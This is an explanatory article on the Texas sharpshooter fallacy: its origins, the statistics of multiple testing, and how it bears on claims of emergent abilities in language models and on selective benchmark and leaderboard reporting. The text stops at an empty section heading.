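# The Texas sharpshooter fallacy in claims about AI emergence and forecasting

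## How choosing the target afterwards weakens evidence

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is the mistake of treating a pattern as confirmation of a hypothesis chosen because of that pattern. The name comes from a joke about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a bull's-eye around the bullet holes and calls himself a marksman. Epidemiologists have used the joke to describe false alarms about cancer, and statisticians recognize a closely related error in testing many hypotheses at once. In artificial intelligence, the fallacy bears on claims that abilities "emerge" suddenly in larger language models, on the benchmark scores that developers choose to publish, and on forecasts so vague that almost any outcome can be counted as a success. Critics in these disputes often use other terms, such as cherry-picking, multiple comparisons or HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

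### The barn and the Texan

The story predates its Texan version. In *Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn described a man who points to a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre, and says he fired the shot from an old fowling-piece at a hundred yards. He did, but he aimed only at the barn door and drew the target around the hole afterwards. Venn argued that people decide what kind of event they are looking at after it has happened, work out how rare that kind is, and then feel as surprised as if they had named it beforehand. He thought this need not lead to error if they chose the kind carefully, but they often don't.

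In *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers traces the idea to a Jewish tale with arrows instead of bullets, and to Cicero, who remarked in 44 BC that anyone who shoots at a mark all day will sometimes hit it. Wagenmakers notes that Cicero's example is slightly different. The archer needs many arrows to hit a fixed mark, while the sharpshooter needs only one bullet because he draws the target around the hole afterwards.

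Decision Science News' *The Texas sharpshooter story* traced the Texan version of the sharpshooter to a 1977 epidemiology paper by Seymour Grufferman, but did not claim that it was the first use. Grufferman was complaining about leukemia clusters for which investigators had first noticed the cases and then chosen the place and time span that best framed them. Popik's *Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy* found the phrase in a New York Times television review from June 1995, and Atul Gawande's *The Cancer-Cluster Myth* (1999) explained it to readers of the New Yorker.

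Gawande's example is four cancer patients on one street. A city has thousands of streets, dozens of kinds of cancer and any number of periods over which to count, so a huge number of clusters are possible. Someone who notices one draws a boundary (this street, these years) that includes the patients and leaves out the healthy people around the corner, then forms the hypothesis that something there causes cancer. When a sceptic asks for evidence, they point to the same four patients who suggested the hypothesis. Those cases don't count as a test, because four patients on a harmless street would have led to the same boundary, hypothesis and supposed evidence.

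### What a search costs

Suppose a researcher runs m independent tests where there is nothing to find, and each has a probability a of giving a false positive, a result that looks like an effect and isn't one. A single test comes out negative with probability 1 − a, and all m of them do so with probability (1 − a)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − (1 − a)^m. At the customary 5% level, one test gives 5%. Twenty tests give 1 − 0.95^20, which is 64%. (If the tests tend to succeed and fail together, as tests on the same people often do, the figure is lower.)

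Gawande reports a calculation of this sort by Raymond Neutra, then California's chief environmental health investigator. With a registry of 80 cancers, Neutra expected 2,750 of the state's 5,000 census tracts to show a statistically significant excess of some cancer by chance alone. More than half the tracts would therefore look like cancer clusters if residents could choose the cancer after seeing the data. Gawande doesn't give the significance threshold, but the formula gives almost the same number at 1%, since 1 − 0.99^80 is 55%, or about 2,760 tracts.

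These figures measure how often luck will fool somebody. What a particular hit is worth depends on a comparison: how often would skill produce it, and how often would luck? Say a skilled shooter hits the target 95% of the time and an unskilled one hits it 5% of the time. If the target was on the barn before the shot, a hit is 19 times as likely from skill as from luck. Now suppose that any of twenty targets would have done, each with its own 5% chance of a lucky hit, and the shooter shows visitors only one that he hit. Luck gives him something to show 64% of the time. The ratio falls to 95/64, about 1.5. (Letting the skilled shooter succeed every single time raises it only to 1.56.)

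A visitor who starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the Texan is a skilled shot should be 66% sure of his skill after seeing the first barn, or 13% sure after seeing the second. If the Texan paints the target after shooting, he is certain to hit it whether or not he is skilled. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the visitor's odds should stay at 1 to 10.

Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, disputes the idea that unreported tests weaken the one a researcher reports. He imagines someone who runs twenty tests and publishes only the thirteenth. On the error-statistical view, which he associates with the philosopher Deborah Mayo, the error rate depends on the whole procedure, including the unreported tests, so it is 64%. On the view Rubin prefers, 64% is the error rate for the claim that at least one of the twenty effects is real, which the researcher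 never made. The claim about test thirteen was tested only once, so its error rate stays at 5%. Rubin compares this to giving a drug test to twenty athletes. Searching the results for a positive one doesn't make the test any less reliable for the athlete who produced it.

Rubin is right about the athletes, but the Texan's case is different. Whether each athlete dopes is a separate question, while the Texan wants visitors to believe one thing, that he can shoot. He would have offered any hit as proof, so every target he might have used counts in judging that claim. Even with the athletes, testing many of them produces false positives. If one athlete in a hundred dopes, and the test has the error rates of the shooter above, an athlete who tests positive has only a 16% chance of having doped, because most positives come from clean athletes. Rubin also accepts that concealing null results may,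 in some circumstances, bias the wider scientific conclusion that people draw from a test.

### When a pattern found afterwards still counts

Many real discoveries began when someone noticed something odd. In the late 1960s the pathologist Arthur Herbst noticed eight patients, aged 15 to 22, with a form of cervical cancer previously unknown at that age. His 1971 paper linked their illness to DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage. According to Gawande, this escaped the Texas sharpshooter fallacy because later studies found the link again. New data can refute a hypothesis in a way that the original cases can't. By contrast, a scientist writing for McGill University describes a search that found a set of microRNAs (small molecules that help regulate genes) that looked like the signature of a particular cancer but proved spurious.

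When new data are hard to get, a researcher can correct for the size of the search. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with twenty tests the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. Some patterns remain significant after any such correction. In the Turkish village of Karain, 25 people out of fewer than 800 developed mesothelioma, a rare lung cancer, at more than seven thousand times the expected rate. That excess was too large to attribute to the number of villages and diseases that could have been searched, and scientists traced it to a mineral in the soil. By contrast, the childhood-cancer cluster in Dover Township, New Jersey, which was heading for litigation when Gawande wrote, was 30% above expectation.

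But the correction requires an accurate count of the tests, which may not exist. Rubin points out that a researcher who keeps testing until they find something has no fixed number of tests, since with a different sample, they might have stopped after two tests or fifty.

Sometimes investigators have an independent reason to choose a target before they see the data. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, scientists already knew which population had been exposed, and they later established a more than hundredfold rise in thyroid cancer among its children. Prior knowledge can also count against a cluster. Neutra calculated that for its cancer rate to rise sevenfold, a population would have to take in 70% of the maximum tolerated dose of a carcinogen over a full year. Such exposure happens in some workplaces but hardly ever in a neighbourhood.

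An explanation thought up after the event is worth much less than one given beforehand. During the 1973 war, the Israeli Air Force asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman why one squadron had lost four planes and another none. He told the officers to stop wasting their time, because chance could easily account for the gap and he knew they would find some differences between the squadrons if they looked.

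### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory gains more support from predicting facts than from accommodating them, that is, being built to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) contrasts William Whewell, who held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance, with John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed "the ignorant vulgar". Keynes sided with Mill in 1921, arguing that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds behind it, and that the support comes from those grounds rather than from the date.

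The strictest position is that facts never support a theory built to fit them, because such a theory was bound to fit, no matter what. Mayo (2008) describes this as a common intuition against "double-counting" and rejects it as a general rule. She points out that "no matter what" could mean no matter what the data were, or no matter whether the theory is true. If someone averages a class's test scores and proposes that the class average is that number, the procedure would have fitted any scores. But the hypothesis could not have fitted these scores if it were false, so they support it as strongly as anything could. Another of her examples is a study that checked a long list of infant experiences (such as weaning and toilet training) against a long list of later traits (such as nail-biting and adjustment to school) and found some high correlations. With so many pairs, some high correlations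 were likely even if every one was an accident. She writes in Error Statistics' *Surprising Facts about Surprising Facts* (2013) that what matters is how severe the test was, meaning how unlikely the hypothesis was to pass it if false.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the problem to overfitting instead. Data contain noise, and a theory that fits every fluctuation also fits the noise, so it will predict new data badly. A score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike helps guard against this. It is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the one-point deduction. If we can inspect two theories and calculate their scores, it makes no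 difference who predicted the data and who accommodated them. If we know only that Penny predicted the later data and Annie built her theory after seeing all the data, we have some reason to trust Penny's theory more.

John Worrall's account fits the sharpshooter case best. Physicists can use the light and dark fringes from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The fringes then support a particular wavelength, provided we have independent reason to think light is a wave, but used this way they don't support the wave theory itself. Likewise, the bullet hole is good evidence of where the Texan aimed if we already know he is a marksman, but it isn't evidence that he is one.

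Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction, according to Dellsén (2025) in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, because when the data came before the hypothesis, we have less reason to suspect that someone faked them to fit it. He thinks prediction may still have advantages of its own. Apart from a few who think prediction matters in itself, these writers mostly treat the order of hypothesis and data as an indirect sign of how the hypothesis was chosen. The order matters most when outsiders can't see how many hypotheses a researcher tried or how freely the researcher could adjust them, and much less once they have the full record of the search.

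### A bad argument for a true claim

A ratio of 1 leaves a claim as probable as it was before. Venn's man had fired from a hundred yards, and he may have been a fine shot for all the spectators knew. The same goes for cancer clusters. Kennedy (1999), in *The New Yorker ignores leukemia in Woburn*, objected that Gawande's essay left out a Massachusetts town where doctors had diagnosed leukemia in 21 children between 1969 and 1986, roughly four times the expected number. A fourfold excess in one town out of thousands doesn't establish a cause, and calling it a painted target doesn't rule one out, so people would have to check the water and the exposure records to find out. Someone who alleges the fallacy but can't say what the other targets were, or when the choice took place, has raised a suspicion but not yet refuted the claim.

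HARKing, cherry-picking and moving the goalposts are related but distinct practices. HARKing means forming a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as if it came first. Cherry-picking means showing the favourable results and leaving out the rest, regardless of when the hypothesis was formed. Moving the goalposts means changing the standard of success once it is clear who has met it.

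The Texas sharpshooter fallacy entered writing on AI through data mining, the automated search of large datasets for patterns. In Mind Matters' *The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacies*, a podcast episode about his book *The AI Delusion*, the economist Gary Smith uses the name for two errors, shooting at many targets and drawing the target after shooting. In the example above, the first error cuts the ratio from 19 to 1.5 and the second cuts it to 1. Usage of the name isn't settled, and Fallacy Files' *The Multiple Comparisons Fallacy* applies it only to the second. Software makes such searches easy, and a program that checks a thousand irrelevant variables at the 5% level will produce about fifty false hits on average.

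Some machine-learning researchers call these habits HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a team that tries various ideas against a benchmark and publishes only the most promising, and they apply the same criticism to the choice of metric and dataset. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) discuss "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks. Students tweak a model by trial and error until it beats the previous best score, and then someone invents an explanation. Gencoglu and colleagues propose that journals accept papers based on the hypothesis and experimental design, before anyone runs the experiment. Bell and Kampman favour preregistration, in which researchers publish their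 hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. They concede that tuning a model is largely exploratory and hard to predict, and suggest that researchers could register their search method instead.

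## Emergent abilities: choosing tasks and metrics after the results

As developers train larger language models on more text, the models' average error at predicting the next word falls smoothly, but particular skills don't always follow the same pattern. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores stay at the level of guessing until models pass some size, then rise well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Critics replied that the researchers' choice of tasks and scoring rules had produced the jumps. They wrote about metrics and multiple comparisons but didn't mention the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

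### How the list was made

Most of the examples come from two collections of tests. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tasks, such as unscrambling words, and MMLU is a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as history and law. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They used no numerical cut-off because they thought any definition of "near-random" would be subjective. They called a task emergent only when both were confident. Their appendix lists 67 emergent tasks, 58 that improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted no group, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to model size. *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, by the paper's first author, Jason Wei, then added 51 MMLU topics, seven tasks from other papers and twelve techniques that help only large models, such as prompting a model to reason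 step by step.

Wei and colleagues chose tasks for their list of emergent abilities by the shape of each task's performance curve. That is harmless if the claim is only that such curves exist. They also published the tasks that didn't qualify, so readers can see that about a third of the BIG-Bench tasks qualified.

The labels are less reliable, because the people who judged the curves were also proposing the idea and because some labels depend on which version of a test was used. The main text counts TruthfulQA, which measures whether models answer questions truthfully, as emergent because the largest Gopher model suddenly did well on it. But the appendix lists performance on BIG-Bench's version as unrelated to model size.

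The models were also far apart in size. Performance on 44 of the 51 MMLU topics first rose above chance with the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). The next smaller model had 7 billion parameters and was trained with about one sixty-sixth of the computation. With no model in between, a sudden jump in performance would look the same as a steady rise.

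### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the metric. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. They assume that a model with N parameters has an average loss of (N/c)^α per token, where c is positive and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as N grows. The loss is minus the logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1.

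Now score the model by exact match, which gives 1 if all L tokens of the answer are right and 0 otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p^L. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer, which is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two metrics give:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
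|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5 at each step, while exact-match accuracy rises by 5 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last. Small test sets make the contrast look sharper. A model that gets 30% of tokens right would answer 0.24% of questions perfectly, so it would have a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

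Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors aren't independent. The derivation also assumes that p rises smoothly on the task being tested, which a smooth curve for average text doesn't guarantee. They therefore tested the derivation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. As the models got larger, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, but when the same outputs were rescored by edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies. Four models are very few for judging whether a curve is smooth, but the larger test could still have counted against the derivation if the small models had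 scored zero.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" applied an existing "emergence score" to BIG-Bench. The score divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). If five models of increasing size score 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5 on a task, the emergence score is 0.5/0.01, or 50, whereas an even climb from 0 to 0.5 gives 4. At most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics had any cases with high emergence scores. Because a high score only suggests emergence, the analysis also used the hand-made labels on Wei's list. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases labelled emergent. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct and no marks otherwise.

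"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used the Brier score to rescore the tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its multiple-choice grade jumps from 0 to 1, but its squared error only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

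Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt improvement. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted only the images whose error was below a cut-off, with some cut-offs the ability to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. They also produced a jump with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models. They compared their reconstruction curve to a "published emergent ability", a BIG-Bench task about the periodic table, although Wei and colleagues had listed that task among those that improve smoothly.

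### Luck or distortion

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" makes two charges, and they need different evidence. One is that researchers looked at so many curves that some were bound to jump by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues multiply at least 220 tasks by about 40 metrics and 10 model families and get about a million combinations. The product is 88,000, and even that is an overcount, because most metrics don't apply to most tasks, as with a gender bias metric and an arithmetic task.

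The number of false jumps to expect depends on the number of curves. The paper doesn't estimate how often noise produces a convincing jump, but if the rate were one curve in a thousand, 88,000 curves would contain about 88 false jumps, more than enough to account for the BIG-Bench list. If researchers scored each task with only one or two metrics, there would be 2,200 to 4,400 curves and two to four false jumps. Luck is also a poor explanation when the same task jumps in separate model families, as modified arithmetic did in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

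The other charge is that the metric makes a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. This isn't a sharpshooter error in the strict sense, because the jump would reappear with new questions and a new family of models. If they were scored by exact match, p^L would bend the curve just as before. Repeating the experiment is the standard way to test a pattern picked out after seeing the results, but here it would only confirm that exact-match scores rise steeply, which both sides accept. The two charges also conflict to some extent, because if the metric produces the jump, chance isn't needed to explain it.

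The experiments mostly support the distortion charge, but the 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Schaeffer and colleagues don't report how many tasks used each metric. If 90% of BIG-Bench's curves used exact match or multiple-choice grade, we would expect about 90% of the jumps to appear there even if the metric made no difference. The figure would be striking if only 40% of the curves used them. The count of 5 metrics out of 39 has the same problem, because a metric that applies to a single task has little chance to show a jump. However, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so the absence of jumps under the other metrics suggests that the jumps disappear when the metric changes. Comparing metrics within each task would settle this better than the totals, and the rescoring of LaMDA does this on a small scale.

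The May 2023 preprint of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for the reported emergent abilities. The conference version that December said it was possibly responsible for some of them, and allowed that others might really appear abruptly. The paper didn't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Who chose the metric afterwards?

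Barnett (2023) shared the paper on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk. A commenter there argued that the sceptics of emergence had committed the sharpshooter fallacy themselves, because they introduced token edit distance to explain away jumps that people had already observed. By contrast, the commenter said, nobody designed the BIG-Bench tasks to display emergence, and researchers had settled on accuracy before they saw how it changed with scale.

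The defender replied that partial credit is natural to want, even for someone who has never heard of emergence. Teachers often mark answers only right or wrong because finer marking takes more work and they can't see what probability a student gives each answer. The defender also predicted that most benchmarks would continue to show gradual progress if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score. The critic asked what those metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since. Another participant added that anyone can redraw a rising curve as a straight line after seeing it, and that doing so predicts nothing.

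The criticism that metrics were chosen after the results fits some of the smoothing metrics better than others. Schaeffer and colleagues adapted token edit distance for their paper, but the Brier score dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics. Developers train language models to reduce cross-entropy, the loss from which the derivation starts, so nobody picked it to make a curve look smoother. Wei and colleagues had already plotted cross-entropy in 2022 for six of their emergent tasks, and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still close to random.

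### Jumps that remain

Wei answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but says that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether the model can add. This is a good reason to report exact match, though it doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model. Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict when the exact-match score would rise sharply. He had seen no substantial evidence that one could do this.

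He also points to tasks where a softer metric doesn't remove the jump. Cross-entropy has a large kink on the task of transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet. For three tasks in which models write out an answer, Wei and colleagues plotted every BIG-Bench metric, including several that give partial credit, and scores rose sharply at the same model size on all of them. These three tasks are weaker evidence than they seem, because one of the partial-credit metrics was ROUGE, which compares overlapping words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a version of ROUGE dropped steeply when the error on each token rose only slightly.

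The multiple-choice results give Wei's side a better argument. In the three such tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, larger models gave higher average log-probabilities to the correct answers and to the wrong ones as well. They explain that larger models make less extreme guesses. Only at a certain size did the two diverge, and that was when accuracy rose. So part of the smooth improvement in small models came from lower confidence and not from any better sense of which answer was right. The Brier score can mislead in the same way. A model that is certain every time, and right on half of its yes-or-no questions, has an average squared error of 0.5. A model that always says fifty-fifty has 0.25, though it knows no more. A smooth curve may therefore be tracking something other than the ability in question. (One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.)

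Another way to look for a threshold is to use a model's loss on ordinary text instead of its size. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Scores stayed near chance until perplexity was low enough and then jumped, as they had when plotted against computation. But the plot included only the Gopher and Chinchilla families, in which perplexity and computation are closely correlated, and it still had no models in the wide gap below the largest ones, so we can't tell from it whether loss is the real trigger.

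Wei's last examples are curves in which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. He doubts that any change of metric would make these curves smooth or predictable. Later work suggests a different explanation for some of them.

### The luck of the training run

Each point on the usual graph comes from a single trained model. Training involves chance, because a network starts with random numbers and sees its examples in random order. Researchers control both with a number called a seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a counting task, using 250 seeds at each size, and on addition, using 200. They then tested the models on longer sequences than any in training. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters: models that had learned the general method and models that hadn't. With the same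 data and settings, some seeds produced a sudden jump as size increased and others produced a nearly straight line.

The most common result across runs jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, there is a 57% chance that its models will all fail below some size and all succeed from that size up. That size could be any of the four larger ones, and a second laboratory using new seeds might well find a different one.

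To illustrate this, Zhao and colleagues plot the most abrupt and the most linear seeds from the counting task, which they picked after seeing all the results. They print the distribution across all the seeds beside these two; showing only the two would have been sharpshooting. Over one range of model sizes in the counting task, average accuracy also fell as models grew, but the average among successful runs didn't. So some of the dips that impressed Wei could come from changes in how likely a run is to succeed.

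The results don't fully support either side of the older dispute. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so a scoring threshold can't fully explain them. There was also a real minimum size. No one-layer model learned to generalize in the addition task, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph with one run per size could misplace the threshold.

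Because training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, the team took two small versions of the language model Qwen2.5, reset their last layers at random 80 times and continued the training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached at least about that level. The split also appeared in the loss. The groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, so this is better evidence about how jumps happen than about models suddenly gaining knowledge.

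### Naming the ability in advance

The broader claim about emergence concerns future models. Gwern, a writer on AI, described the "blessings of scale", meaning that problems with simple neural networks vanish when the networks are very large and trained on enough data. Wei likewise expects further scaling to unlock more emergent abilities. Neither statement specifies an ability or the model size at which it will appear, so both are hard to prove wrong. Any new skill in the next model counts as emergence, and the absence of one can be explained by saying the model may have been too small. Wei and colleagues also allow that some abilities may never emerge, and that better data or training can bring others to smaller models. They list 14 BIG-Bench tasks that a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM could do but the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models couldn't.

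A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared the warning that models will suddenly become competent hackers once developers use 10^28 arithmetic operations to train them with the warning that this will happen at some level nobody can predict. The participant found the second more worrying. No training run could refute it, since the jump might always come with more computation. Each larger model could, however, refute a more modest version of the scaling hypothesis, which predicts that larger models will keep getting better at predicting text.

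Some predictions about emergent abilities were made before the results. With one worked example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and suggested a different design. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without that change, so GPT-3's developers hadn't foreseen the effect of scale. Wei and colleagues also listed 45 BIG-Bench tasks that no model could yet do as candidates for future emergence. This avoids choosing tasks after the results, but the list doesn't specify a model size, a score that would count as success, or how many of the tasks are expected to show a sudden improvement.

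Those who think the jumps are predictable have to meet the same standard. Researchers can't use low loss on general text to predict when a model will be able to hack a computer unless they know how the two are related. In the test Wei describes, researchers would measure accuracy and cross-entropy in small models, predict the cross-entropy of a large one, and convert that into a forecast of its exact-match score. Fine-tuning, or extra training on one task, might also help. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that some abilities emerge at smaller scales in fine-tuned models. Before anyone trains the large model, a forecaster could therefore look for early signs of an ability in small ones and commit to the size at which it will emerge.

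## Benchmark results: choosing which scores to show

Companies usually announce a new language model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. After seeing the results, a company can choose which benchmarks to mention and which version of the model to enter. Leaderboards add another selection by naming whichever model scored highest. Critics mostly write about selective disclosure and the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate the winner's ability.

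### Which benchmarks the announcement mentions

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, and others listed it under categories such as reasoning.

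Anyone comparing two new models will therefore often find few scores in common. This doesn't show that developers hid bad results, because Baack and colleagues could count only the scores that appeared, not the tests that developers ran and left out. They think the announcements show a curated subset of each company's internal tests, which is likely, but there are also innocent reasons for the small overlap. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out in 2025, so they had little time to appear in a second announcement. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need their own tests. And it leaves out model cards, which are more technical and may include scores missing from the announcements.

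If developers did leave out the benchmarks they lost, the effect could be large. Suppose two models are equally good and each has an even chance of beating the other on any of 20 benchmarks. Each developer can expect to win about ten and has a 99% chance of winning at least five, so both could publish a table showing only wins over the other.

The direct solution is for an outside evaluator to run the same tests on every model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI among the independent organizations that track new models this way. The evaluator still has to choose the tests, but can do so before the next model exists.

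### Which version of the model gets the score

A developer can also use different models for different benchmarks, producing a table of scores that no single model achieved. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

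The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which members of the public type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of these contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 (43 including a separate leaderboard for vision models) and ten from Google. Developers saw their results privately and could release only the variant they preferred. According to the paper's conference abstract, one of Meta's 27 became public, in second place. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta had picked the highest. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer with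 its own models on the leaderboard.

To see what picking the highest would do, suppose a developer submits several identical copies of one model. Each copy's score differs from the true one by luck. Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, which is 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The average of the copies' scores is still right, but the developer keeps the luckiest copy. With normally distributed errors, the best score will exceed the true one by this much on average:

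| Identical copies tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 12.7 points |
| 50 | 14.3 points |

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, simulated the effect for identical copies of a model. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 for the same case, using an approximation that runs somewhat high. The two estimates are only a few points apart, and even an 18-point advantage would mean winning just 53% of votes against an equally good model.

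LMArena and the researchers actually disagree about variants that differ in quality. A summary box in the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, though the revised main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the gain depends on how much the variants differ, a number the researchers had chosen themselves. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation doesn't separate choosing a lucky score from choosing a better model, and that benchmarks are partly meant to identify the better model.

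The second objection is mostly right. In one of the paper's examples, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3. The best of 50 variants should score about 47 points above the average. About 4 of those points come from luck, because noise accounts for 40/440 of the total variance. The other 43 are real, in the sense that new voters would also prefer the chosen model.

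But a rival that submits only one variant has no such choice, so a developer with weaker models on average can still rank above one with stronger models. A model can also please Arena's voters without being better at everything. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

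Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the noise was enough to move a model past four competitors. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

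#### Why similar variants gain less

On Chatbot Arena, luck differs even between identical copies of a model because different voters judge them on different prompts. On a fixed benchmark, all the variants answer the same questions. Questions that happen to suit one variant will probably suit the others, and a developer gains nothing by choosing among variants that share the same luck. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With the same noise as before, choosing the best of 27 variants would add 4.0 points at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 12.7 at a correlation of 0 and nothing at a correlation of 1.

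Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical allowance as 5 to 19 independent ones. The range is wide because the correlation between variants is hard to estimate. In one family of five models, it was 0.90 across all the questions but only 0.46 for the score used to rank them. That score weighted two tests equally, and the smaller one, a set of mathematics problems with 9% of the questions, accounted for 91% of the random variation.

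#### What Arena changed

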